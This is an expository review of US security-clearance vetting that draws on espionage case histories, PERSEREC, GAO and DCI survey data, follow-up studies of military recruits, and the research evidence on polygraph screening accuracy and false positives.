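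Herbig also describes a recheck that helped expose a spy. Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer who had been selling the names of trainees to Russia since 1994, did not pass a routine polygraph test in October 1995. That result led to surveillance and an investigation of his travel and finances, and he was arrested in November 1996.

A reinvestigation can also do harm. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at the aircraft maker Northrop, was deep in debt after his marriage failed in 1984. His five-year reinvestigation was approaching, and he feared he would lose his clearance and his job. He tried to get out of debt by selling secrets about stealth aircraft to the Soviets, but the FBI intercepted him. If he had expected help with his debts instead of dismissal, he might have told someone about them. One case can't show how often this happens, but it is a reason to consider what people under strain expect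 to happen to them when they are vetted.

### How investigators caught them

In every period, surveillance and tips account for roughly three-fifths of the known ways investigators caught spies. Confessions, telephone taps and offers to sell information make up much of the rest. The remaining category includes suspicious polygraph results and financial analysis of people already under suspicion. Herbig warns that agencies often hide their methods, so these figures are a poor guide to how much vetting contributed.

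Colleagues sometimes tipped off investigators. Michael Allen, a civilian clerk for the Navy in the Philippines, copied many documents, spent freely and boasted of knowing foreign agents. His co-workers reported him, and investigators filmed him stuffing classified papers into his clothes. In another case, two people walked in on Jeffrey Carney, an Air Force sergeant, while he was photographing secret documents, but they apologised for disturbing him and left.

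Herbig calls the decline in long spying careers heartening. Better counterintelligence may explain some of it, but recent spies have also had less time to spy. Someone who began in 2012 could not have spied for five years by 2015, and the longest-lasting spies from the 1990s may still be undiscovered. The 18 per cent figure for the latest period will probably rise as more of them are discovered.

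### Cases since 2015

Victor Manuel Rocha's case shows how a late discovery can change the record. Rocha joined the State Department in 1981, held Top Secret clearances and served as US ambassador to Bolivia. In 2024 he pleaded guilty to acting as an agent of Cuba and received a 15-year sentence. Prosecutors said he had begun working for Cuban intelligence in 1973. That date places him in the database's first period and means he was already working for Cuba when he passed his first vetting and the rechecks that followed.

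Peter Debbins, a former Army Special Forces officer, pleaded guilty in 2020 to conspiring with Russian military intelligence. His involvement also began before he had access to secrets. The conspiracy dated from 1996, before he became an Army officer, and he later held a Top Secret clearance. The Rocha and Debbins cases suggest that people who join the government while already working for a foreign service were not only a problem of the early Cold War.

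Jareh Dalke's case is a more direct failure of initial vetting. He joined the National Security Agency in June 2022 with a Top Secret clearance and left within a month. By that autumn he had offered secrets to an FBI agent posing as a Russian and told the agent he was in debt. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to almost 22 years in prison. He committed the crime so soon after his vetting that a later change in his life is a weak explanation for the failure.

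Two later cases resemble those of the young service members who sold secrets in the 1980s. Korbein Schultz, an Army intelligence analyst with a Top Secret clearance, sold documents for about $42,000 to a contact he believed was in Hong Kong. He received a seven-year sentence in April 2025. Jinchao Wei, a sailor with a clearance who served on the assault ship Essex, sold technical manuals to a Chinese intelligence officer. A jury convicted him in August 2025, and a judge sentenced him to more than 16 years in January 2026.

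These cases were selected, so they can't show whether espionage is becoming more common. All five men had passed American vetting, but what it could have found varied. Investigators had years to discover what Rocha and Debbins were hiding, whereas Schultz may have had nothing to hide when the Army cleared him.

### Crises and self-justification

Many spies were in some kind of trouble when they began. Herbig and Wiskoff found reports of a personal upheaval, such as a death in the family, a divorce, a new love affair or a move, in the months before the first attempt at espionage for 41 of the 150 people they studied (27 per cent). Carney was visibly distressed. He was a gay man in an Air Force that he knew was hostile to gay people, and he asked his supervisors in Berlin to take away his clearance. They sent him to counselling but left him in his job, and he began to visit East German agents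 who treated him kindly.

The true share could easily be higher than 27 per cent, since newspapers seldom report the private lives of obscure spies. But a higher figure would not make crises good predictors, because most people have ups and downs within any eight-month period, as Herbig and Wiskoff point out. Their list of life events also includes happy ones, such as an engagement.

For Project Slammer, researchers from several agencies interviewed convicted spies between 1983 and 1998, often in prison, to try to understand their reasoning. The researchers also gave many of the spies psychological tests and spoke to some of their friends, relatives and colleagues. An interim report from 1990 described people who thought of themselves as special and deserving, felt trapped in a bad situation and did not believe they were bad. These spies found security measures easy to get around and took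 this as a sign that the information could not be very important. If that is right, lax protection helps spies excuse what they do as well as giving them the opportunity.

The project's evidence is weak, however. According to Herbig and Wiskoff, interviewers asked different people different questions under different conditions and did not define their terms strictly, and the agencies suspended the work. The spies were explaining themselves after capture, when they had reason to make their choices sound understandable. The interviewers did not put the same questions to loyal staff, many of whom may also think they are special and the security rules are silly.

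### What the missing loyal staff would tell us

The most quoted result from these files may be that 80 per cent of the 150 spies in the 2002 report had shown at least one behaviour or condition that the adjudicative guidelines treat as a concern. The commonest were these:

| Concern | Share of the 150 spies |
|---|---|
| Foreign attachments, such as relatives abroad | 44% |
| Debts that made them willing to sell information | 39% |
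| Illegal drug use | 27% |
| Heavy drinking | 27% |
| Allegiance to another country or cause | 20% |
| Spending beyond their known income | 18% |
| Gambling | 9% |
| Crimes against people or property | 7% |

The 80 per cent is a kind of sensitivity, the share of spies who had a warning sign. To judge how well a warning sign predicts espionage, we also need the share of loyal staff who had one. If 20 per cent of loyal clearance holders had one, finding it would quadruple the odds that someone was a spy. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance would rise to about 1 in 25,000. If 80 per cent of loyal staff had one, it would not help an adjudicator distinguish them from spies. Herbig and Wiskoff say that they could not determine how common such problems were among cleared staff, and that the problems do not predict espionage.

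Even with a figure for loyal staff, a fair comparison would be difficult. Reporters search a famous spy's past for heavy drinking and debt, but nobody examines loyal colleagues in the same way. Such problems are more likely to be missed in obscure spies, because reporters may not have looked at all. The debt category also covers only debts that made someone willing to sell secrets, which excludes loyal staff by definition.

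The reports compare the spies with the American population in one respect. Naturalised citizens were 17 per cent of the spies in the 2002 report but 3.8 per cent of the population in the 2000 census. However, the relevant comparison is with people who had access to secrets, and the share of naturalised citizens among them may have been quite different. The spy cases also span half a century, while the population figure is for a single year.

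A better study would match each spy with several loyal colleagues of the same age, job and clearance. Researchers would then code everyone's vetting file from before the espionage began, without knowing which files belonged to spies. That would show whether debt or drinking was more common among future spies, though with a few hundred cases the study could detect only fairly large differences.

The reports are more informative when they compare spies with one another, because this doesn't require a comparison group of loyal people. Wood and Wiskoff found that people caught on their first attempt were younger, more often single or divorced, and more likely to have volunteered for money. Those who succeeded in passing information were better educated, usually married and more often civilians. The stereotype of the spy as a reckless young man with debts therefore fits those who failed better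 than those who did most of the damage.

### All 68 had been cleared

GAO counted 68 convicted Defense Department spies for 1982 to 1999, all of whom had held clearances. A reader might conclude from this that vetting stopped nobody.

The figures prove that vetting misses some people, but they don't rule out that it stops others. People mostly need a clearance before they can take the secrets that would get them convicted, so would-be spies whom vetting turned away rarely appear in the files.

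A record of 68 convicted spies who had all been cleared is consistent with very different levels of sensitivity. If 68 future spies applied for clearances and the department cleared them all, vetting would have had a sensitivity of zero. If 680 applied and the department turned away 612, its sensitivity would have been 90 per cent. Both cases would produce the same record if the courts eventually convicted everyone who got through.

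The PERSEREC files contain at least two people who tried and failed to get access to secrets. Buchanan was caught before his clearance came through, but his offers to the East Germans and Soviets gave him away. Glenn Shriver took money from Chinese intelligence officers and applied to the CIA on their behalf. He didn't get the job and went to prison for four years. It is unclear whether the CIA's vetting exposed him or the agency already knew. Both men had dealt with a foreign government before they were caught. An applicant who would have started spying ten years later leaves no such evidence. If an agency rejected him because of his debts, its records would show only that he had debts, as many other applicants do.

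## Studies that follow vetted people over time

To learn whether a problem such as debt makes an applicant more likely to sell secrets, researchers can record what investigators knew about a group of people at the time of vetting and then see how those people behaved. Unlike the files of caught spies, such a study includes people who caused no trouble. The main American studies follow young military recruits and measure discharge from the armed forces, not espionage.

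### What predicted discharge

The American armed forces give an "unsuitability discharge" to people they release early for not meeting their standards of behaviour. The reasons range from poor motivation to drug use and crime. These discharges are common enough to study. Flyer reported that in the mid-1980s about one in five recruits with a high school diploma, and more than one in three without one, left this way during their first tour.

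Flyer ran what he believed was the first test of whether the findings of background investigations predict later behaviour. In the mid-1960s he compared about 12,000 Air Force recruits whose investigations had turned up something unfavourable with a control group. The recruits with unfavourable findings were more likely to be discharged later, and the risk rose with the seriousness of the findings. A conference paper he co-wrote gives the number of recruits as 17,000, and neither account gives the size of the difference in discharges.

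*Personnel Security Prescreening* (Crawford and Trent, 1987) reproduces unpublished results from a 1985 analysis by Flyer, who followed about 150,000 men who had enlisted in the mid-1970s and undergone a background investigation. Some were "issue cases", in which investigators had found possible adverse information and often had to look further. The table shows the percentage of each group that the services later discharged as unsuitable.

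| | Army | Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school graduates, issue case | 36.2% | 31.8% | 61.1% |
| High school graduates, no issue | 17.7% | 22.6% | 26.5% |
| Non-graduates, issue case | 54.9% | 58.8% | 61.1% |
| Non-graduates, no issue | 34.7% | 43.7% | 47.2% |

The figure of 61.1 per cent appears twice for the Air Force, and one of the two may be a misprint.

Among high school graduates, recruits whose investigation had raised an issue were twice as likely to be discharged in the Army and about 40 per cent more likely in the Navy. But a diploma mattered at least as much. Navy recruits with a clean investigation but no diploma were discharged at a higher rate (43.7 per cent) than graduates whose investigation had raised an issue (31.8 per cent). A diploma is also much cheaper to check than a person's whole background.

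Flyer estimated that 8 to 10 per cent of investigations of enlisted personnel became issue cases. If 10 per cent of the Army graduates' investigations did, the label would have applied to about 19 per cent of those later discharged and about 8 per cent of the others. An issue case's odds of discharge would then have been about 2.3 times those of the graduates overall. These data provide no evidence about espionage, but if the label multiplied the odds of espionage by the same amount, it would raise the chance that someone becomes a known spy from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 43,000.

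Combining several predictors works better. Flyer told a Senate subcommittee in 1985 that the services could sort recruits on entry into groups with discharge rates from about 8 per cent to over 50 per cent. He considered this about as accurate as predicting training success from aptitude scores. But adjudicators ignored most of these differences, because they refused about 5 per cent of people and treated the rest as equally acceptable. Flyer wanted the services to pick the steadiest recruits for sensitive jobs, just as they picked those with the highest aptitude scores for technical ones.

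### Predicting the investigation itself

Crawford and Trent tested whether a cheap questionnaire could predict the outcome of an expensive investigation. Their sample was 3,257 recruits who had passed their service's own early screening. As applicants, the recruits had answered questions about school, jobs, habits and minor misbehaviour. The researchers used about half the sample to identify which answers were associated with issue cases, and the other half to test the resulting score.

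In the second half, the score had a biserial correlation of 0.36 with whether the investigation became an issue case. A biserial correlation treats a yes-or-no outcome as if it came from an underlying continuous scale. The ordinary correlation was 0.22. Among the fifth of recruits with the worst scores, 23.6 per cent had issue cases, compared with 4.4 per cent of the fifth with the best scores. Rejecting the worst fifth would have removed about 42 per cent of the issue cases, but more than three-quarters of those rejected would have had no issue in their investigation.

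Smoking was the best single predictor, followed by starting to smoke young. Being suspended from school at an early age, having a tattoo and having been fired from a job also ranked high. Crawford and Trent thought the problems at school and work suggested general unreliability. However, the scoring reflects whatever was correlated with trouble among young Americans in the mid-1980s, and a tattoo would probably predict much less today.

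The study also predicts what investigators will find rather than what recruits will do. The issue-case label was unreliable even as a measure of what investigators found. The Army and the Air Force denied clearances to 21 people in the sample, 14 of whom had not been labeled issue cases.

### From discharge to espionage

Crawford and Trent considered using espionage as their outcome but decided that it was too rare for anyone to show that an existing test could predict it. Even if Flyer's 150,000 men had all held clearances for 30 years, only one or two of them would have become known spies. Suppose that 10 per cent of staff have some warning sign and that they are twice as likely as other staff to become spies. About 18 per cent of spies would then have the sign. A researcher would need roughly 125 known spies to be reasonably confident of detecting the difference between 10 and 18 per cent,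 which would mean following more than 12 million careers.

Researchers use discharge as a substitute for espionage and unauthorized disclosure. Flyer thought it relevant because he regarded the later discharge of someone picked for a sensitive job as partly a failure of screening. He also warned that people discharged from such jobs often leave bitter and short of money, with knowledge of secret equipment and procedures. This worry is plausible, since some spies have sold what they remembered from an earlier job.

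However, the reasons for discharge had little to do with secrets. Flyer counted 27,234 enlisted people who had undergone a background investigation and were discharged for behavioural reasons between fiscal years 1980 and 1984. The services gave "security" as the reason for only 24, fewer than 1 in 1,000. The largest group, 46 per cent, fell under headings such as poor motivation and failure in training. Another 1,151 were discharged for homosexuality, which was against the rules of the time but had no bearing on their reliability. Anything that predicted discharge was therefore partly predicting whom the armed forces would choose to expel.

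Recruits are also younger than most recent spies, and poor schooling and trouble with rules seem to fit the spies who failed on their first attempt better than those who succeeded. The follow-up studies are good evidence that vetting can help fill sensitive posts with people who will behave well. They are weak evidence that it can keep out impulsive amateurs who might try to sell secrets, and they provide almost no evidence about careful or trained spies.

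### How much investigators find

Information about a person's past is useful only if investigators find it. In the early 1960s Flyer surveyed more than 20,000 Air Force trainees and picked out 50 with serious problems, such as police offences, psychiatric treatment or a poor record at school and work. With the trainees' cooperation, these problems were left off their official forms. Air Force investigators then carried out normal background investigations and found nothing unfavourable in about half the cases. Flyer blamed them for not contacting the people who knew most and not asking the right questions. The study is small and old, but it is valuable because the researchers already knew about the trainees' problems.

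The DCI Security Committee's *Personnel Security Survey* (1980) is much larger, but it covers only what investigators found. The committee advised the Director of Central Intelligence, who then headed the American intelligence agencies. The survey included 5,204 investigations that ten agencies ruled on between October 1978 and January 1979. Investigators found adverse information in 1,261 of them, or 24 per cent. Of the 1,730 adverse findings, 26 per cent concerned drugs or alcohol, and fewer than 1 per cent concerned loyalty.

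The committee also compared sources of information by dividing each source's share of the adverse findings by its share of the checks, so that an average source would score 1. An interview with the applicant scored 2.96 and a police check 2.03. Acquaintances whom investigators had found themselves scored 1.96, but references named by the applicant scored only 0.45, presumably because applicants name their friends. Polygraph tests scored highest, at 14.96. However, the comparison included only one agency's tests, and its examiners usually tested people after the investigation, when they could confront them with its findings.

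Applicants admitted 47 per cent of the adverse matters and lied about 21 per cent. Nobody had asked them about another 23 per cent. The committee thought this last figure too high and was surprised by how little drug use the agencies had found. Investigators recorded drug experimentation in only 4 per cent of cases, although one agency's recent study of several thousand people had found it in 46 per cent. Two agencies with intensive interviews recorded it in 14 and 18 per cent. The populations differed, but most agencies were probably missing much drug use because they did not ask about it carefully.

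### The audit of 530 investigations

In 1999 GAO took a random sample of 530 investigations for Top Secret clearances, made up of 226 first investigations and 304 reinvestigations. The Defense Security Service, which did background investigations for the Defense Department at the time, had finished them in January and February of that year. Federal standards required information in up to nine areas. The sampled investigations lacked required information in at least one area in 92 per cent of cases, and in two or more areas in 77 per cent.

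In 84 cases, or 16 per cent, investigators found a possible reason to refuse a clearance but did not pursue it. One systems engineer told them that he had failed a polygraph test about his loyalty and could not explain why. The Service did not retest him or document the failed test. Another person's credit report showed a mortgage $10,000 in arrears. That person denied knowing about it, and nobody contacted the lender.

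GAO blamed the Service's management, which from 1996 had relaxed its rules, dropped its quality checks and trained staff poorly in the new federal standards. Adjudicators could return an incomplete file, but the extra work often took another six months, so they frequently decided cases without the missing information.

The next table compares GAO's results with the scores from the DCI Security Committee's survey to help judge whether the missing parts were useful. The categories match only roughly, and investigators may have changed their methods in the twenty years between the two.

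| Area | Score as a source of adverse information, 1978–79 (average is 1) | Investigations that fell short, 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Residence | 0.34 | 54% |
| Birth and citizenship | not scored | 51% |
| Employment | 0.82 for records, 1.23 for interviews | 47% |
| Character references | 0.45 if named by the applicant, 1.96 if found by the investigator | 36% |
| Local police and court records | 2.03 for police records | 30% |
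| Education | 0.13 for records, 0.34 for interviews | 23% |
| Federal agency records | 0.22 to 1.03 | 10% |
| Credit and finances | 0.65 | 1% |
| Interview with the person | 2.96 | 1% |

Some of the most common gaps were in areas that had seldom produced adverse information. Confirming an address can help establish a person's identity but rarely reveals a problem. Investigators almost always interviewed the person being vetted, which was one of the most productive steps. The gaps in police records and employment interviews are more worrying, as are the 84 cases in which investigators dropped a lead. GAO could not tell how many other problems the incomplete investigations had missed.

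Finding more problems would not necessarily make the findings more predictive. If investigators missed half of all problems among the Army graduates, as in Flyer's test, and the missed problems were as serious as the others, finding them all would raise the share of issue cases from 10 to 20 per cent. Sensitivity for later discharge would double from about 19 to 37 per cent, but so would the false positive rate, from about 8 to 16 per cent. Finding an issue would still multiply the odds of discharge by about 2.3. A clean result would be slightly more reassuring, because the discharge rate among people with no issue would fall from 17.7 to about 15.4 per cent.

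On these assumptions, complete investigations would catch more of the people who later fail, but adjudicators would be no better at distinguishing them from others with the same problems. GAO did not follow the 530 people, so its audit cannot be used to test this. Only about 40 of them had complete files, too few for a useful comparison even if someone had traced their later careers.

### How often adjudicators refuse, and whether they agree

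Adjudicators reject only a small share of the cases they decide. In the DCI Security Committee's survey, agencies decided against 254 of the 5,204 people (5 per cent), including some they turned down for reasons other than security. In Crawford and Trent's sample, the Army and the Air Force denied clearances to 1 per cent, and another 5 per cent of cases were still undecided.

*An Analysis of Clearance Review Decisions* (Crawford, Youpa and Hagan, 2000) reports that the Defense Department as a whole issued almost 400,000 clearances and special access approvals in 1998 and denied or revoked 3,129, less than 1 per cent of its decisions. Adjudicators left another 14,703 cases unfinished because the person was no longer under the department's authority. If some of these people left because they expected a refusal, the count of denials and revocations understates how many people vetting removed.

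In the 1980 survey, agencies treated adverse information very differently. One agency decided against all 52 people about whom it had such information, while two others, with 37 such people each, decided against none. The committee could not establish why, but suggested that some agencies might have set higher standards, considered different kinds of people or investigated differently. Because each agency judged its own applicants, the figures cannot show whether two adjudicators would disagree about the same person.

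Some of the decisions reflected the attitudes of the time. Homosexual conduct counted against the applicant in 23 of the 30 recorded instances, but an adult felony did so in only nine of 22. Even perfect agreement among adjudicators would not show that they are right about what makes someone a risk.

Appeals offer a better test of agreement because two sets of officials consider the same case. Soldiers and civilian employees of the Defense Department who challenged a refusal could appear before an administrative judge, who made a recommendation to an appeal board. Crawford and colleagues found that in 742 such cases, the judges recommended refusal 63 per cent of the time and the boards refused 75 per cent of the time. The judges and boards agreed in about 80 per cent of cases.

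This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the judges and boards would have agreed in about 57 per cent of cases if they had decided at random with the same refusal rates. Their actual rate of agreement was a little over halfway between that figure and 100 per cent. The boards also read the judges' recommendations before deciding, which probably increased the agreement. The refusal rates imply that in about four in five of the disagreements, the judge favoured the person and the board did not.

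People who appeal have unusually difficult cases, so first-line adjudicators may agree more often about ordinary files. An agency could measure this by giving the same files to several adjudicators without telling them what the others had decided.

A 2024 study of 437,162 people in the Defense Department's vetting system, summarised in PERSEREC's *Selected Reports*, found weak but statistically significant links between race or gender and several outcomes, including how long a decision took and the chance that it was unfavourable. The researchers did not establish what caused these links.

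### What rechecks find

Flyer saw three possible reasons why so many cleared recruits were later discharged. Investigators might have missed a problem, adjudicators might have made poor use of the findings, or the problem might have arisen after clearance. Rechecks are the main remedy for the third.

The DCI Security Committee's survey included 1,434 people who had already been through a full background investigation. The new investigation found adverse information about 21 per cent of them, compared with 26 per cent of the others in the survey. Agencies decided against 49 of them (3.4 per cent), compared with 5.4 per cent of the others. At least 70 per cent of the information behind those 49 decisions was no more than five years old, so many of the problems had probably arisen since the earlier investigation. Drugs and alcohol were the most common reason for the decisions.

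Periodic rechecks find such problems late. If a problem is equally likely to arise at any point between reinvestigations, the average wait until the next one is two and a half years when they are five years apart, and five years when they are ten years apart. The wait was often longer in practice because reinvestigations were overdue, including about 600,000 at the Defense Department in 1999, according to GAO. From November 1998, a late reinvestigation had to cover only the most recent five years, so an incident from seven years earlier could be missed entirely.

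Continuous vetting could remove most of this delay for anything that appears promptly in a database. The idea dates back to at least 2013, when PERSEREC published a report on an earlier Automated Continuous Evaluation System.

But records contain only part of the relevant information. In its survey, the DCI Security Committee listed 409 separate reasons for decisions against applicants. Education, employment, police or credit records contributed to 37 per cent of them. Another 29 per cent drew on interviews with people who knew the applicant, but on none of those records. The remaining third came from other sources, such as federal files, polygraph tests and the applicants' own admissions. Automated checks can cover far more today than investigators could in 1980, but they still miss what a supervisor notices and does not report, as happened with Jack Teixeira, the airman who posted secrets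 online.

Colleagues also miss warning signs. Flyer described an Air Force study in which investigators interviewed the relatives and co-workers of servicemen who had killed themselves. In about half the cases, nobody had seen any behaviour that foreshadowed the suicide. Suicide is very different from espionage, but the result suggests that people in serious trouble don't always show it.

Rechecks have the same problem with false alarms as other kinds of vetting. If all 4.2 million clearance holders were rechecked and 3.4 per cent received adverse decisions, as in 1980, about 140,000 people would lose their clearances. With about 14 known spies active at any one time, at most 1 in 10,000 of those people would be a known spy. Drug use, crime or debt might still justify the other decisions.

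The Performance Accountability Council's coverage figures do not show whether continuous vetting catches any spies. An alert may have contributed to an espionage case without the public hearing of it. More useful figures would give the number of alerts, the share investigators confirmed, the number of clearances revoked as a result, and the number of people later charged with espionage or unauthorized disclosure.

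## Experiments and field data on polygraph screening

In the DCI Security Committee's survey, polygraph tests turned up far more adverse information per check than any other source. This may be because the test detects lies, or because people who believe it does tell the examiner things they would otherwise keep to themselves. Most polygraph research examines how well the test detects lies about a known incident, such as a theft. There is much less evidence about screening, in which an agency asks applicants or staff general questions when it is not investigating a particular incident.

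### How the test works

A polygraph records a person's breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and skin conductance, which rises with sweating. In the Energy Department examinations described in the National Research Council's 2003 review, the examiner put tubes around the person's chest and abdomen, plates on two fingers and a blood pressure cuff on one arm. The person then answered yes or no to questions such as "Have you been involved in espionage against the United States?" A round of questions lasted four to seven minutes, and an examination could include many rounds. If nothing needed explaining, the session took about two and a half hours.

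The session began with an interview in which the examiner went over the questions in advance. Examiners may also use this interview to convince the person that the polygraph will catch any lie. For example, they may ask the person to lie about something unimportant and then show that the polygraph detected it. According to the National Research Council, examiners sometimes deceive the person during these demonstrations.

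Every reaction that a polygraph records can also occur when people tell the truth. A loyal employee's heart may race from fear of a false accusation, just as a spy's may from fear of exposure. Examiners therefore compare a person's reactions to questions about the matter at issue, called relevant questions, with reactions to other questions. In the oldest technique, the other questions are innocuous, such as "Is today Monday?" But even honest people may react more strongly to a question about espionage than to one about the day of the week. The National Security Agency was using this technique for screening at the time of the review.

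The comparison question technique mixes questions about espionage with questions that make honest people uneasy too, such as "Have you ever stolen a small object from your place of work?" In theory, a loyal employee will worry more about the theft question than about the espionage questions, and a spy will do the reverse. The Energy Department's Test of Espionage and Sabotage uses this technique. But a loyal employee may well worry more about the espionage questions, because a wrong verdict on them could end her career and a petty theft would not. The National Research Council called the theoretical rationale for the polygraph "quite weak" and found no serious effort to test it.

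A third technique, the concealed information test, works like a multiple-choice quiz. An examiner investigating a burglary might ask whether the burglar came in through the front entrance, the kitchen door or the bathroom window. Someone who denies all knowledge of the burglary but keeps reacting most strongly to the correct answers probably knows something about it. The examiner has to know details that innocent people don't, so agencies cannot use this technique for ordinary screening.

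After the test, the Energy Department's examiner reported a "significant response", "no significant response" or "no opinion", and three colleagues also evaluated the charts. A significant response led to more questions or testing. Examiners often tell the person which topic seems to be causing a problem and ask why. If the person misunderstood a question, the examiner can explain it and run the test again, so the result depends on the conversation as well as on the charts.

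### Why general questions are harder to judge

A person asked "Did you take the file home yesterday?" knows the true answer, but it is harder to know the true answer to "Have you disclosed classified information to any unauthorized person?" An engineer who once mentioned a project's name to her husband may not know whether to say yes. Another engineer who did the same may have forgotten it or think it trivial, and his physical response to the question may be quite different. The National Research Council saw no sign that any agency had clear and stable criteria for judging answers to such questions.

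General questions also weaken the comparison the test depends on. A question about any unauthorised disclosure, at any time, is a lot like a question about any theft from work. The National Research Council thought it plausible that this similarity makes lies harder to pick out.

Examiners also have different expectations in screening. In most studies of known incidents, around half the people tested are guilty, but a screening examiner may test people for years without meeting a spy. This may affect how the examiner questions people and reads their charts.

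Even a perfect lie detector could reveal only what applicants have done or now intend, not what they will do later. The National Research Council found no evidence, or even a plausible theory, linking lies about past drug use to later disclosure of secrets.

### Studies of known incidents

The National Research Council found 194 studies of polygraph accuracy, but only 57 met minimal scientific standards and contained usable figures. The standards required, among other things, that researchers establish who was lying without relying on the test, and that the people scoring the charts not know the answer. All 57 studies tested people about specific incidents, although four also used general questions to imitate screening. In a typical experiment, some volunteers committed a mock crime and then denied it. Most volunteers were students, military trainees or people recruited through workplaces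 and employment agencies.

The review measured accuracy with the index from the earlier example of ten spies among 10,000 staff. The index is the area under a curve that plots the share of liars caught against the share of truthful people flagged, as the examiner moves from the strictest setting to the most sensitive. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen liar has a more suspicious chart than a randomly chosen truthful person. The percentage of correct results also depends on the setting and on how many people are lying, so an index of 0.86 does not mean that 86 per cent of results are correct.

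| | Laboratory experiments | Field studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of results | 52 | 7 |
| Examinations | 3,099 | 582 |
| Median accuracy index | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Spread | 0.81 to 0.91 (middle half) | 0.71 to nearly 1 (all seven) |

These results are clearly better than guesswork, but they vary widely. Among studies that wrongly flagged about 10 per cent of truthful people, the share of liars caught ranged from 43 to 100 per cent. The experiments were small, with a median of 48 people, but the National Research Council thought chance alone did not account for the differences. It found little explanation in the studies' size, quality or funding. An agency therefore can't assume that its own tests are as accurate as the median experiment.

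The review also found no sign that accuracy had improved over time. The National Research Council was concerned about research funding because the main American sponsors also used polygraphs or trained people to administer them. It had heard credible reports of suppressed findings and of researchers removed from their posts, but did not investigate those reports. A rough comparison showed little difference in results by funding source.

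### Why real tests are probably less accurate

Polygraph examiners have argued that experiments understate accuracy, because a volunteer in a mock theft has little to fear. Higher stakes might make a guilty person react more strongly to the relevant questions, but they might do the same to an innocent person who fears a false accusation. The National Research Council found too little evidence to decide between these possibilities.

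It had another reason, drawn from medicine, to expect real tests to be less accurate. New medical tests seldom perform as well in general use as in their first trials, where experts apply them to clear-cut cases under good conditions. Polygraph experiments have similar advantages. Their examiners are usually better trained than those in the field, and they test people during or just after the mock crime, so nobody has had time to forget it.

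Field studies use real suspects, but researchers often learn who was guilty only because someone confessed. The National Research Council illustrates the problem with an example in which 200 of 300 guilty suspects fail the test. The police press harder when a suspect fails, so they get confessions from 60 of the 200 who failed and only ten of the 100 who passed. A researcher who studies only the confirmed cases will find that 60 of 70 guilty people failed, a sensitivity of 86 per cent, when the true figure is 67 per cent. The high median for the field studies may partly reflect this selection, even though the review excluded studies with no independent evidence of the truth.

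Field examiners usually know something about the case before they start, and a suspect may become more nervous if the examiner expects them to be guilty. Having someone else score the charts later does not remove that effect.

Accuracy may also differ between groups, but researchers have hardly studied this. In one set of 1,141 training examinations, truthful African American examinees failed significantly more often than truthful white examinees. A later set of 375 tests showed no reliable difference by race. The first set is weak evidence because it was never written up as a research report, but an agency that screens thousands of people should know whether its test is equally accurate across groups. Deliberate evasion may lower accuracy further, especially among the trained spies whom agencies most want to catch.

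### Experiments that imitate screening

A few experiments used general questions, but the guilty participants were still lying about a recent staged offence. In the first of three experiments that Barland, Honts and Barger published in 1989, examiners failed to identify 66 per cent of the guilty people. Examiners caught more of the guilty people in a second experiment but had little success identifying which offence each had committed. Two small pilot studies of tests for job applicants ranked in the bottom quarter for accuracy among all the studies reviewed.

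The best result came from the Energy Department's Test of Espionage and Sabotage. The Defense Department's polygraph school ran three studies of the test. In the one that met the review's standards, the test had an index of 0.90, a sensitivity of about 85 per cent and a false positive rate of about 22 per cent. Even if those figures held in real use, screening 10,000 staff with ten spies among them would flag eight or nine spies and about 2,200 loyal people.

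The National Research Council thought that the way the school ran its studies made the test look better than it was. The researchers had told the liars to confess as soon as an examiner challenged them, so when someone failed the test but did not confess, the examiner knew the result was probably wrong and could look for an innocent explanation. If he found one, the researchers sometimes dropped the person from the study. If 30 of 100 truthful people failed and the researchers dropped ten of them, the published false positive rate would be 20 out of 90, or 22 per cent, instead of 30 per cent.

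Examiners in real screening also ask people to explain their reactions, so some of this questioning is realistic. However, real spies can invent explanations, which the liars in these studies were told not to do.

Only one study, Brownlie, Johnson and Knill (1998), dealt with real screening. It examined 769 tests of applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport. The tests covered traffic and felony convictions, bankruptcies and recent marijuana use, and the results correspond to an index of 0.81. The study did not meet the review's minimal standards, and examiners scored the charts by impression, so other examiners might do better or worse. The questions were also much clearer than those about foreign contacts or disclosures, since most people know whether they have been bankrupt.

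These studies are too few and too flawed to give a reliable accuracy figure for screening. The National Research Council judged that screening is almost certainly less accurate than testing about a known incident. Agencies could not calculate accuracy from their own records, because none collected data in a form that would show how often their results were right.

### The polygraph profession's figures

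The American Polygraph Association, the largest American association of examiners, has defended screening. According to Cumming, it cited 80 research projects published since 1980 that put the polygraph's accuracy between 80 and 98 per cent. It conceded that few of them dealt with screening, which it blamed on a lack of research money. But it saw no reason to expect much lower accuracy in screening, because the instrument records the same bodily reactions as in other tests. Accuracy also depends on the questions, however, and the same sensors can give worse results if the person being tested does not know what counts as a lie.

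In 2011 the association published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of many studies, covering 3,723 examinations. It estimated an accuracy of 89 per cent for tests about a single event and 85 per cent for screening tests that cover several issues, with a plausible range of 77 to 93 per cent for the screening figure. Pooling reduces the effect of chance, but it can't remove a bias that many of the studies share. More than half of the people in the pooled examinations were lying, which is very different from conditions in an agency where almost everyone is loyal.

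By 2019, supporters of the comparison question technique were claiming an accuracy of 90 per cent or better. That year, the psychologists Iacono and Ben-Shakhar reviewed the newer research in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*. They concluded that the quality of the research had changed little since 2003 and that the earlier review's main conclusions still stood, including that the technique beats chance but has an unknown error rate. Their article is about tests in criminal cases, where an examiner can ask about a known event, so it does not support the idea that newer research has settled the matter for screening.

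This dispute over percentages has limited importance for screening, because even if the association's figures are right, they do not justify treating someone who fails as a probable spy. Suppose a screening test gives the correct result for 85 per cent of loyal staff and 85 per cent of spies. Among 10,000 staff, ten of them spies, it would flag eight or nine spies and about 1,500 loyal people. At 90 per cent, it would flag nine spies and about 1,000 loyal people.

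### Admissions and deterrence

A better argument for the polygraph is that it can elicit admissions and deter misconduct even if it is not very accurate. An applicant who admits to having sold documents has given the agency valuable information, regardless of the polygraph readings. A clerk tempted to sell documents may decide against it because he has a test next year. The National Research Council thought that screening probably had some value for both purposes.

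Intelligence agencies seem to have valued admissions most. Cumming cites a 1983 review by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science. The review found that the CIA and the NSA used the polygraph mainly to encourage admissions. The NSA's adjudicators gave the most weight to what the person said before or after the test. The CIA claimed to have classified research supporting its tests but would not let the reviewers see it.

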